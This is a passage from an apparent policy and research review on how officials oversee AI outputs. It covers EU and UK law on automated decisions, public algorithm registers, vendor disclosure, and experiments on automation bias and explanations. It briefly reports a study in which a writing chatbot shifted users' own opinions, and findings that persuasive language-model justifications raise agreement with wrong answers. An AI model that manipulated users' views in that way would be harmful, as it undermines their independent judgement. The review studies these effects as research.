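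Such reliance is difficult to prove. Mrs Hallam sees only her own cancellation letter, not how the department has treated a thousand other flags. The Court set no threshold, so it is unclear whether following 70 per cent of flags would be enough. Even a very high rate is ambiguous, as with the override rates discussed earlier. A department could follow 95 per cent of flags because it checked them all carefully and found that 95 per cent were right, or because it checked none and overrode 5 per cent for other reasons. The phrase "determining role" suggests that influence matters more than agreement, but to measure influence a court would need to know what officers would have decided without the flag.

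The Court relied on the referring court's description of how banks behave rather than investigating this itself, as Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for constitutional scholarship, explained soon afterwards. The ruling establishes the legal consequences when an institution relies strongly on a score, but it is poor evidence of how many institutions do so.

### What an explanation must contain

The Court considered what explanations must contain in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit-assessment company. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the company's automated assessment indicated that she could not afford it. The company later gave her information showing that her credit standing was very good. It said that certain social and demographic data had received "equal weighting", which did not explain the refusal or why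 it contradicted her credit standing.

An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she needed much more: the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores from the months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer. The Court of Justice (CJEU) instead required the company to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly and concisely enough for her to understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would meet that standard. According to the CJEU's press summary of the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

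The Court suggested it might be enough to tell her how much different personal data would have changed the result. That is a counterfactual explanation, which on its own would not reveal Mrs Hallam's duplicate wage entry.

The judgment offers a remedy because it addresses the accuracy of data through a separate right to see the data. If she used both rights, the counterfactual would direct her to her earnings and the record would show two employers for March. But she would have to know that both rights exist and compare the two answers herself.

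Trade secrets do not automatically justify refusing such a request. A company that claims one must give the disputed material to the regulator or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that normally excluded access when a trade secret was at stake. When a public agency buys a system, a confidentiality clause in the vendor's contract therefore cannot settle in advance whether the information must be disclosed.

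The explanation goes to the affected person, though, and usually after the decision. The ruling does not require the agency to show it to the caseworker or housing officer. It can affect their reliance on the system only if the affected person raises it with them in a complaint, or if the agency, which must be able to explain the system to claimants, decides to explain it to staff as well.

### The gap in UK law

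The UK kept a version of the GDPR after it left the EU and has since rewritten the part on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added Article 22C, which took effect on 5 February 2026. It covers significant, solely automated decisions that use someone's personal data. The organisation must tell the person about such a decision, let them put their side and challenge the result, and have a human step in if they ask.

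These safeguards do not apply if a human was meaningfully involved in the decision, even if the AI output materially influenced it. Huq (2026) examines this gap in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, an article for the UK Constitutional Law Association. By adding a caseworker, an agency may end the claimant's rights under Article 22C without ensuring an appropriate decision. A caseworker who reads the file and then follows a wrong flag is still meaningfully involved. If the caseworker merely clicks "accept", the safeguards should apply, but the claimant receives the same letter in both cases and cannot easily tell which happened.

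The SCHUFA ruling would help some of these people by treating the output as the decision. But it came after the UK left the EU, so British courts may consider it without being bound by it.

Huq looks for a remedy in the common law, the law judges have developed through cases. Public authorities have a duty to inquire, known as the Tameside duty after a 1976 dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. The council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with schools open to all, but a newly elected council decided to keep them. The education secretary doubted that the new council could select pupils in time, because teachers had threatened not to cooperate, and ordered it to carry out the original plan.

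The House of Lords, then the highest court, found the order unlawful. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them.

Huq applies the same test to officials who act on AI recommendations. Where an output materially influences a decision, the authority should inquire into the facts of the case and whether the system is suitable and reliable. This inquiry should be more thorough when the authority relies more heavily on the system. A benefits agency that stops payments mainly because of flags would have to know how often the flags are wrong, and perhaps whether they are accurate for people whose employers change payroll firms. This duty has an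 advantage over Article 22C because it still applies when a human makes the decision.

The duty to make inquiries is weak because of how courts enforce it. In a 2014 case about the reburial of Richard III, the High Court held that the authority itself decides which inquiries to make. Judges intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough to decide. The missing information must be so important that deciding without it was irrational, so showing that another inquiry would have been sensible or desirable is not enough.

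Suppose the benefits agency tested its flags two years ago and found 90 per cent of them correct. Many employers have since changed payroll software, and the agency has not repeated the test. Repeating it would plainly be sensible, but a court could still find that a reasonable authority might have been satisfied with the old one. Mrs Hallam would then lose on this point, even though the flag against her was wrong.

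Paul Craig, whose textbook *Administrative Law* Huq discusses, doubts that this standard is enough when AI contributes significantly to a decision. He wants a more demanding duty to inquire, and suggests that courts scrutinize decisions more closely where AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq replies that the existing standard can adapt, because the information an authority needs depends on the circumstances. An authority that relies heavily on a system may therefore act irrationally if it knows little about the system's reliability. In 2019 the Court of Appeal held that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is to have the relevant information, which gives Huq's view some support.

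Huq's approach requires no change in the law and seems adequate when an agency asked nothing about its system. It is weaker when the agency asked too little, as in the payroll example. That failing is likely to be more common, since most agencies will have some test report or vendor assurance on file. Craig's stricter review would catch this failing, but it would also involve judges more in technical questions about how much testing is enough, which the present standard leaves to the agency.

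Neither version gives Mrs Hallam notice or an explanation. She would have to suspect that a system was involved before she could challenge what the agency knew about it. Better knowledge of the system's error rate would not be enough for her caseworker to identify which flags are wrong. The caseworker would need access to the records behind each flag, and a court might regard checking them as part of the ordinary inquiry into the facts. A later section covers how courts have dealt with particular government systems.

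### What public registers disclose

People who cannot tell from a decision letter that an agency used AI might find out from a public register, a published list of the systems that public bodies use. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened the first city registers in September 2020. By 2024, 69 were active worldwide, according to a count cited in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026).

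Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, counting what the standard fields contained and coding the free text for what it revealed about data, administrative procedure and human discretion. One author did the first round of coding, and the team settled disagreements by discussion. They did not measure agreement between independent coders, so the counts are more reliable than the interpretations of the free text.

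The entries came from 42 organisations, although the federal government has more than 200 departments and agencies. Forty-four per cent of the systems were in development and 39 per cent were in production. About a fifth used personal information, and nearly a quarter of the entries did not specify data practices. Many entries listed shorter queues or less work for staff as expected benefits, but few described how staff learn to interpret outputs or recognise failures. Some described error-prone tasks, such as checking identity documents, without mentioning possible mistakes.

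Government employees were the intended users of 86 per cent of the systems, which Das and colleagues describe as internal deployment for efficiency. But a tool that only officials see may still determine how they treat the public. In one example from the study, Canada's border agency uses a name-matching system, Fuzzy Search, to flag high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. Its register entry includes almost nothing about how officers review the matches, so a reader cannot tell whether a flag is a suggestion or triggers a mandatory search.

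The register also has no entry under the name Chinook, a widely criticised tool that immigration officers have used to process visa and permit applications. The tool may be listed under another name, but an applicant who had read about Chinook in the press would not find it by searching for that name. The impact assessments that the Canadian directive requires are also scarce. Das and colleagues cite a separate tracking project in which only 4 per cent of 303 automated tools had a publicly available government assessment. Some of those tools may have fallen outside the directive, so the figure does not measure how often departments break the rule.

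The British and Dutch registers are older. The UK launched its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in 2021 and made it mandatory for central government departments in 2024, by policy rather than statute. The Netherlands opened a national register in December 2022. The Dutch standard covers general information, safeguards and how a system works, mostly in free text. It has no separate field for training data, so readers may not find out what data a model was trained on.

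Nieuwenhuizen's (2024) empirical study of the Dutch national register, as summarised by Peljto and colleagues, found that more than half of municipalities had registered nothing and only 5 per cent of entries included an assessment of fundamental rights. Oversight bodies and campaigners found the information of limited use. Yet registering a system made civil servants consider whether it was justified, what its legal basis was and how they managed its risks. If that effect is real, registers may influence which systems agencies adopt more than how caseworkers treat the flags those systems raise.

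Germany has no federal AI register. Peljto and colleagues audited two existing platforms against checklists of transparency goals drawn from a 2025 proposal for a national register. The platforms were Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten, a government catalogue of AI projects, and Plattform Lernende Systeme, a broader collection of AI applications. Several goals went unmet, above all documentation of training data and risk assessments. Despite the word "perspectives" in its subtitle, the study did not survey what Germans think of registers. Neither platform was built to be a national register, so the study is better evidence of what Germany lacks than of how well the platforms serve their intended purposes.

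Definitions of AI can leave out systems that matter to the people they affect. European Commission guidelines from February 2025 place some uses of linear and logistic regression, two common statistical methods, outside the AI Act's definition, but include expert systems, which apply hand-written rules. An agency that followed this definition might register a chatbot but omit a simple risk score used to decide who is investigated for fraud. The Act's planned EU database will also list systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in a section that the public cannot see.

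### What vendors tell agencies

Most public-sector AI comes from private vendors, and agencies can disclose only what they know about it. A study of records requests to 42 American agencies found that the agencies consistently lacked basic information about their AI systems, such as the training data. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, tries to remedy this with the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions for vendors.

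For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies, and had two experts review 39 forms completed by vendors. Governments wanted to use the forms to assess risks and make checks before buying, whereas vendors often treated them as marketing or a low-risk formality. The answers often lacked the detail on design, evaluation and governance needed for a purchasing decision. Vendors had reasons to be cautious, including legal risk, competitors who could read the answers and uncertainty about how agencies would interpret them. The coalition's own review mainly checked that vendors had completed the form, not whether the answers were accurate.

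The sample was small and came from organisations involved with the coalition, which probably care more about disclosure than most. The reviewers also had technical expertise that many purchasing officers lack, so ordinary buyers may get even less from the forms. Kuehnert and colleagues still think the forms are useful for starting a conversation, to be followed by testing or outside evaluation. That fits Huq's duty to inquire, since an authority that files a vendor's vague answer without asking more learns little about reliability.

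Neither an agency nor a reader of its register entry can interpret an override rate without error rates. An entry stating that an officer makes the final decision would not show whether officers overrode one flag in three or one in ten thousand. A statute is similarly limited as evidence of practice, because it establishes only what officials must do.

The AI Act's staggered dates could let researchers test whether its oversight duties help officials catch wrong outputs. The duties apply to newly marketed systems from December 2027, but may not apply to unchanged older systems used by public authorities until August 2030. If agencies began recording overrides and planting known errors now, researchers could compare how often officials catch wrong outputs before and after the duties apply, using the older systems as a comparison group. Agencies that replace their systems early may also train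 their staff better, which could bias the comparison.

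## Experiments with civil servants and police officers

Laws that leave the final decision to a human rest on the assumption that the human will notice at least some wrong AI outputs. Experiments can test this assumption because researchers choose what the output recommends and randomly assign who sees which version. Few experiments involve public officials, who are busy and hard to reach. Of the experiments below, one tested civil servants, one tested police officers, and the others tested students, members of the public, military cadets or private-sector professionals.

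### Algorithms compared with human experts

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who study public administration, ran three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. The largest group was made up of civil servants. Participants made an employment decision about school teachers, using predictions of how well the teachers would perform. Some read that an algorithm had made the predictions, and others read that human experts had. Participants also received a warning signal, the researchers' term for information from another source that contradicted the prediction.

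In all three experiments, participants were not significantly more likely to follow the algorithm than to follow the human experts. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report no evidence of automation bias.

That conclusion depends on measuring automation bias against deference to people. If 60 per cent of participants followed the algorithm despite a good warning signal, and 60 per cent followed human experts despite the same warning, the experiment would find no difference, even though most participants had followed advice they had reason to doubt. So the results suggest that labelling advice as algorithmic does not increase deference, but not that people weigh warning signals well. If officials defer to any confident prediction, replacing the algorithm with a panel of experts would not help.

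The experiments could also have missed small differences. If each split its participants evenly between the two sources of advice, the margin of error on the difference would be up to 8 percentage points with 605 people and just over 5 with 1,345. A true difference of 3 points could easily go undetected, even though it would change 3,000 of every 100,000 decisions.

The experiment with 904 people also tested selective adherence by varying whether the advice matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group. Participants were more likely to follow advice that matched the stereotype, such as a low score for a teacher from an ethnic minority, whether it came from the algorithm or from human experts. The civil servants did not show this pattern.

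### Why the civil servants differed

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested the civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority used an algorithm with discriminatory effects and wrongly pursued thousands of families for fraud. They suggest that the scandal made civil servants more aware of discrimination and algorithmic bias.

This is plausible, but the experiment with civil servants differed from the earlier one in its participants and timing. Civil servants may have been less prone to selective adherence all along, perhaps because their work trains them to treat similar cases the same way. They may also have recognised what the experiment was about. Someone who has just read about a discriminatory algorithm may take special care over a survey question that combines an algorithm with a minority teacher, without changing how they process files at work.

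Chance could also explain part of the difference. A significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other do not establish that the two groups differ. Suppose the stereotype raised adherence by 8 points in the earlier experiment and by 3 points among civil servants. With samples of this size, the 8-point effect would be statistically significant and the 3-point effect would not, but the 5-point gap between them would be well within its margin of error of about 8 points.

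Testing civil servants and other people at the same time would separate the effect of occupation from that of timing. If awareness of the scandal explains the finding, the stereotype effect should return among civil servants as memories of the scandal fade, and should be stronger among those who know little about it. Until someone tests this, the finding is weak evidence that civil servants are immune to selective adherence.

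A military experiment has a similar problem. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares automation bias and algorithm aversion in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and 702 members of the public. The public answered in 2022, before chatbots became widely used, and the cadets in May 2025. The paper argues that the surveys are still comparable, but any difference between the groups could partly reflect three years of growing familiarity with AI.

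### Police officers and escape routes

Another Dutch experiment shows that people aware of the scandal could still prefer advice that matched their own judgement. In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested 124 police officers in May and June 2021, a few months after the scandal brought down the Dutch government. The officers read about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing, and chose between two places to intercept the suspects. A mock AI system, based on one that the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of them.

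The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to find out which place most would consider sensible. After the cash-machine robbery, for example, officers expected the suspects to flee by motorway in a fast car. The system randomly recommended either the place near the motorway or the other one. Some officers received a short explanation, such as that suspects in robberies often flee via the motorway, or that the other place would stop them from escaping into the next town. Officers then rated how much they trusted the recommendation, from 1 to 7.

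| Average trust in the recommendation | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fits officers' usual judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Goes against it | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Officers trusted recommendations about 0.38 points more when the advice fitted their usual judgement, a statistically significant difference. Explanations raised trust by an estimated 0.13 points, which was not significant. Selten and colleagues conclude that prior knowledge matters far more than explanations. Their data are less conclusive, because the plausible range for the effect of explanations runs from −0.13 to 0.40 points, and the upper end is about as large as the estimated effect of agreement.

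The kind of explanation also matters. An officer could not check the claim about the next town against any record, and according to the theory section, such explanations would do little to improve reliance. A note that a camera had filmed the car on a particular road would have tested an explanation that officers could check. Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025) later propose in *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* that an explanation should ideally help an officer decide whether to follow, reject or cross-check a recommendation, and that its success depends on the person, the task and the organisation.

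The experiment provides less evidence about what officers do than about what they trust. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were slightly more likely to follow it. According to the paper's simpler statistical model, an officer with a trust score of 5 would follow the advice about 58 per cent of the time, and one with a score of 6 about 63 per cent. At that rate, a difference of 0.38 in trust corresponds to a difference of about two percentage points in following the advice. This correlation may partly reflect what officers already preferred, because an officer who favours the place near the motorway will probably trust a recommendation to go there and also choose to go.

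The researchers asked some participants to choose without a recommendation, but left this group out of the analysis because it did not bear on their hypotheses. Without that comparison, the analysis cannot show whether the advice changed anyone's mind. The scenarios also had no correct answer, so the experiment cannot show whether officers' resistance to unexpected advice led to fewer mistakes or more.

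### Catching errors in immigration cases

*Will Algorithms Blind People?* (Janssen, Hartog and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which the cases had correct answers. Participants granted or refused asylum requests and residence permits in 30 cases based on Dutch immigration rules. They worked without help, with suggestions from hand-coded "business rules", or with suggestions from a machine-learning model. Participants using the business rules could see which rules and data had led to a suggestion, while those using the machine-learning model saw only the model's level of certainty. In both conditions, half of the suggestions were wrong, and participants did not know this in advance.

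| Average correct decisions out of 30 | No suggestions | Machine learning | Business rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced participants | 21.20 | 23.13 | 24.33 |
| Experienced participants | 25.20 | 26.17 | 27.27 |
| All | 23.20 | 24.65 | 25.80 |

Participants did not follow the suggestions blindly. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have got 15 cases right. With business rules, participants made 4.2 mistakes on average, so they must have rejected at least 72 per cent of the wrong suggestions, even if every mistake came from accepting one. With machine learning, the minimum was 64 per cent. The totals do not show how many mistakes came from rejecting correct suggestions.

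Janssen and colleagues conclude that algorithms help people decide correctly more often and that transparent algorithms help more. The benefit from the suggestions is surprising because, on a yes-or-no question, suggestions that are wrong half the time are no better than a coin toss unless people can recognise the mistakes. The improvement may have come from the displayed rules, which could have reminded participants of a legal condition they had overlooked, or from obviously wrong suggestions, which could have prompted them to reread the case.

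If so, the experiment supports giving officials access to the rules and data behind an output, as Mrs Hallam's caseworker would need. It is weaker evidence for replacing machine learning with rules, because the two experimental conditions differed in more than transparency. A machine-learning suggestion shown with the relevant legal conditions might have worked just as well.

The evidence on experience also needs care, because most participants were master's students and the "experienced" ones had only applied for a Dutch visa or residence permit themselves. They got about three more cases right than the other participants with either kind of suggestion, but four more without any. So they knew more about immigration decisions, but the totals don't show that they were especially good at spotting an algorithm's mistakes. The experiment also can't show whether years of deciding such cases would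 help an immigration officer.

### Correcting a discriminatory recommendation

Officials may also need to correct a system that is accurate on average but treats some groups unfairly. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied this problem with 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. They made decisions about applicants similar to those many officials make, though they were not public officials themselves.

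For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 people to act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers against the clock, which stood in for job performance, and played a game in which they could return borrowed money or keep it. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of machine-learning model. The "generic" models could use applicants' gender and nationality, and the "fair" ones could not.

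Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, with advice from a fair model, advice from a generic model, or no advice. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed or how much that applicant had repaid. The researchers told those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Professionals who received advice from either model also saw how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade. They therefore had system transparency and a case explanation, and they were free to override the advice.

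The professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Without AI, they had favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Professionals who used them discriminated against women and Italians. With a fair model, the gender difference disappeared but the nationality difference remained.

Disclosure did not make people more careful with the system that needed more care. One reason may be that they were not rewarded for correcting it. They were paid for picking applicants who performed well, and the generic models predicted performance more accurately than the fair ones in the researchers' checks. A public official with a legal duty to treat applicants equally, and a realistic chance of having to defend the decision, might respond differently to the same warning.

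Even when the model clearly preferred one applicant, however, the professionals chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice, so Gaudeul and colleagues describe their behaviour as algorithm aversion. If the generic model had decided alone, its preferred applicant would have won every time. Human involvement therefore weakened the model's discriminatory influence, but it weakened the fair model's influence just as much.

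Unlike the police researchers, Gaudeul and colleagues also analysed the choices of people who decided without AI. Professionals who preferred German applicants chose more of them, and this preference had about the same influence whether they used a fair model, a generic model or no model. Such professionals will appear to follow the AI more readily when it recommends a German, even if they do not consider advice that matches their preference more reliable, because they would often have chosen the German anyway. Some of the apparent selective adherence in other studies may likewise be people making choices they already intended to make.

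*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), the Commission's summary of the experiment, recommends a shift from relying on individual overseers to a wider system of technical checks, organisational rules and monitoring of results. The experiment found individual overseers inadequate but did not test the wider system, so it supports moving away from the former better than it supports adopting the latter.

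### Accountability and generated text

The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did not have to justify their choices to anyone. Theory suggests that having to do so matters, and in earlier experiments some forms of accountability made people check automated aids more carefully. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc designed a follow-up to their own earlier experiment to test whether accountability also reduces selective adherence. The abstract of *Can accountability moderate decision-makers’ biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?* describes repeating that experiment while randomly telling some participants, before they decided, that they would be held accountable, but it reports no results.

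Even a positive result would not show which kind of accountability helps. The Joint Research Centre also interviewed 13 of its participants, who saw themselves as representing their employers and were unwilling to challenge company guidelines. When fairness conflicted with the company's interests, they put the company first. Making such people answer to their managers might strengthen that tendency, which would fit the earlier theory that people move towards the views of an audience whose preferences they know. To find out, an experiment would have to compare accountability to a manager with accountability to an independent reviewer.

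Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, designed two survey experiments around the concern that officials could rely too much on an algorithm because they fear punishment for departing from its advice. Experiments on blame can help show whether that fear is justified by estimating the penalty an official would face (*B* and *F* in the earlier model). To learn how officials respond to the penalty, researchers would also have to vary it and observe the officials' decisions.

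None of the experiments in this section varied whether decisions could be appealed. Researchers could easily add this by telling half of a group of caseworkers that an applicant may appeal to an independent tribunal and the other half that the decision is final, with some wrong outputs in both sets of cases. If appeals improve reliance, caseworkers who expect them should reject more wrong outputs without rejecting more right ones. Varying whether caseworkers can open the underlying records would also test whether appeals help only when caseworkers can check the outputs.

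Participants in these experiments received predictions, grades or recommended choices, but many officials now use language models to summarise files and draft decisions. These tools could influence officials more subtly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which a chatbot that helped people write shifted both the opinions in their texts and their own opinions towards those it suggested. An official who reads a generated summary before the file may never form an independent view to compare with the summary. Overrides are also harder to define when an official edits three sentences of a draft and leaves the rest. Instead of counting overrides, an experiment could plant a false statement in a summary and count how many officials find it.

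### What hypothetical cases leave out

Survey experiments are good at isolating causes. Because agreeable advice was randomly assigned to police officers, the difference in their trust is unlikely to come from age or training. But the size of an effect in a survey may be a poor guide to its size at work. Surveys leave out features of office life, some of which would strengthen the effect and others weaken it.

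These experiments are probably too reassuring because they don't reproduce the workload of real casework. Participants in the immigration study took between 20 and 75 minutes to work through 30 short cases, and some quit because it took too long. A caseworker facing a deadline cannot quit, and accepting the AI's output is often the quickest way to finish. Police officers often have to decide quickly too, as Selten and colleagues point out, but they work in small teams where a colleague might question a bad recommendation.

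The lack of consequences may have the opposite effect, because people who know that no real family will lose its rent money have less reason to read carefully. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* gives this some support, since the studies that found automation bias among experts doing realistic tasks had much weaker evidence of it than studies of online workers. Real officials may therefore be more careful than survey participants when they have time, and less careful when they don't.

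Volunteers may also differ from their colleagues. About 400 police officers received the survey, and 124 gave usable answers. Officers interested in AI may have been more likely to respond, and they may be keener on such systems or more critical of them than the rest of the force.

Perhaps the largest gap in these studies is that participants used a system that was new to them, and only for between a few minutes and just over an hour. In the immigration study the system was wrong half the time, which would make people wary. Automation bias is better documented in fields such as aviation, where people have used highly reliable systems for years, and Selten and colleagues warn that it could grow among officials in the same way. A caseworker who has checked 500 flags and found 490 of them correct has good reason to trust the next one, but is also more likely to miss an error such as a wage entered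 twice.

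## Experiments on whether explanations improve reliance

An explanation improves decisions only if it helps people tell wrong outputs from right ones, as argued in the theory section. Researchers have tested whether explanations do this, mostly in experiments with members of the public recruited online. In most cases, explanations made people follow AI outputs more often, whether or not the outputs were right. The clearest exceptions are explanations that make an answer easy to check.

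### Separating help from persuasion

An explanation can improve people's decisions without helping them judge whether the AI is right. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed eight studies in which explanations had seemed useful. In all eight, the AI alone did better than people using it. In one, people working alone spotted fake hotel reviews 51.1 per cent of the time, the AI 87.0 per cent, and people who saw the AI's output with an explanation 74.6 per cent. An explanation that only persuaded people to agree with the AI more often would have moved their accuracy towards 87 per cent without helping them catch any of the AI's mistakes.

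A more informative experiment compares four arrangements: the person alone, the AI alone, the person with the AI's output, and the person with the output and an explanation. The difference between the last two is the effect of the explanation. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) isolates the same effect by revealing the prediction and the explanation in separate stages of one decision.

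Researchers then measure separately how often people agree with right outputs and with wrong ones. An explanation that helps people judge should increase agreement with right outputs but not wrong ones, while one that only persuades increases both. The comparison is more informative when the AI is about as accurate as the participants, because if the AI is more accurate, following it every time may be the best they can do.

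### What each type of explanation offers

Each main type of explanation gives people something different to check. The hypothetical examples below show how each type could explain the flag on Mrs Hallam's claim.

| Type | Example | What the caseworker can check |
|---|---|---|
| Feature weights | "Earnings gap: +60 points. Second employer: +15." | Whether the factors are sensible and the inputs correct |
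| Counterfactual | "No flag if recorded earnings were £1,140 lower." | Whether that amount matches an entry in the record |
| Similar cases | "15 of the 20 most similar claims had undeclared income." | Whether those claims really resemble hers |
| Stated confidence | "90 per cent confident." | Nothing in this case, though the agency can test the figure over many cases |
| Cited source | A link to the two payroll entries for March | Whether the entries exist and fit the school's letter |

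Feature weights, the most common type of explanation in the experiments, show how much each input raised or lowered the score. A system can reach a wrong answer from sensible factors, so the weights may not reveal the error. For example, an earnings gap is a good reason to suspect undeclared income, but a duplicate entry also produces such a gap.

### Early experiments on transparency and effort

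One of the first large tests gave a discouraging result. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments, with 3,800 people in total, who estimated apartment prices with help from a simple statistical model. In the main comparisons, everyone saw the same features of each apartment, but only some saw the model's formula, which used either two features or all eight.

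People who saw the two-feature formula were better at guessing what the model would predict. They did not follow its predictions more closely on ordinary apartments, although doing so would have made their estimates more accurate. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment far too high. People who could see that figure also corrected the price less than people who could not.

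The researchers suspected that the formula gave people so much detail that they overlooked the odd layout. Two later experiments support this. When participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, those with the formula corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. The three-bathroom apartment was invented and had no true price, so the results for it show how far people departed from an implausible prediction, not how accurate they were.

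Bansal and colleagues used an AI that was about as accurate as their participants, so that people and AI could correct each other's mistakes. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89 per cent of the time. Those who also saw the words behind the recommendation highlighted were right 88 per cent of the time, and explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either.

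The average combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people found its mistakes easy to spot. The researchers also tried presenting the case for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. This made people agree less with doubtful recommendations but did not significantly improve their overall accuracy.

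Other researchers tried to change how people used explanations. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021), participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced whichever ingredient had the most carbohydrates. An AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation at once. To make others think first, the researchers had them click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first. The table shows how often the 199 participants in the analysis identified the right ingredient to remove.

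| | No AI | Immediate explanation | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When people had to think first, they followed wrong suggestions 48 per cent of the time instead of 64 per cent. But they still did much worse on meals where the AI was wrong than people with no AI at all. Their overall score hardly changed, so they must have lost most of what they gained there on meals where the AI was right. The averages imply that they were right about 67 per cent of the time on those meals, against 72 per cent for people who saw the explanation immediately. Every version of the AI included an explanation, so the experiment measures the benefit of thinking first, not of explanations.

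Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) suggested in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people rarely use explanations to catch mistakes because checking is often as much work as doing the task without the AI. They asked 340 people to find the true exit from mazes, with an AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. Half of the participants also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path crossed a wall.

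On small and medium mazes, the path made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. On the largest mazes, which took effort to solve alone, people with the path accepted fewer wrong exits and were more accurate overall. A further 170 people received the same path in words ("left, up, right"), which is much harder to follow, and accepted wrong exits about as often as people with no explanation. In a small follow-up, 15 people saw the part of the path beyond the wall in a different colour, and none of them accepted a wrong exit. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. This fits the earlier argument that officials will check an output only when the likely benefit exceeds the effort.

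### Written justifications and cited sources

Language models can now justify any answer in fluent prose, but recent experiments suggest that these justifications have the same weakness as highlighted words. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a class or whether someone's income exceeded a threshold. All of them saw a language model's prediction, and some also saw the model's justification, written in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

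The justifications did not significantly change accuracy. People followed the predictions more often with a neutral justification than with none, while the extremely persuasive style seemed to have less effect, perhaps because it was overdone. Much of the added agreement seems to have come from cases where the model was wrong, but this evidence is weaker than that for the other findings because it comes from an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance.

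*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested the same point directly and also tested the effect of citing sources. Its 308 participants each answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional assistant answered half of the questions wrongly. Its answers came with a written explanation, links to three web pages, both or neither. The first two columns of figures below come from the experiment. The last two, calculated from the first two, show the share of final answers that would be correct if the assistant were right half the time or nine times in ten and people behaved the same way.

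| The answer came with | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Correct if AI is right 50% of the time | Correct if AI is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, whereas sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones, as a helpful explanation should. When the assistant is usually right, a persuasive explanation can still lead people to more correct answers than sources alone, because they reject fewer of the assistant's right answers. An agency that measured only overall accuracy might therefore choose explanations without noticing that its staff had become worse at catching mistakes.

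The sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When the AI's answer was wrong, participants who clicked were right 37.0 per cent of the time, against 24.2 per cent for those who had links but did not click. Participants chose whether to click, so part of that difference may be because those who clicked were already more careful. The links were real and mostly accurate. Several participants found an answer more credible simply because it had links, so invented or irrelevant sources could make reliance worse.

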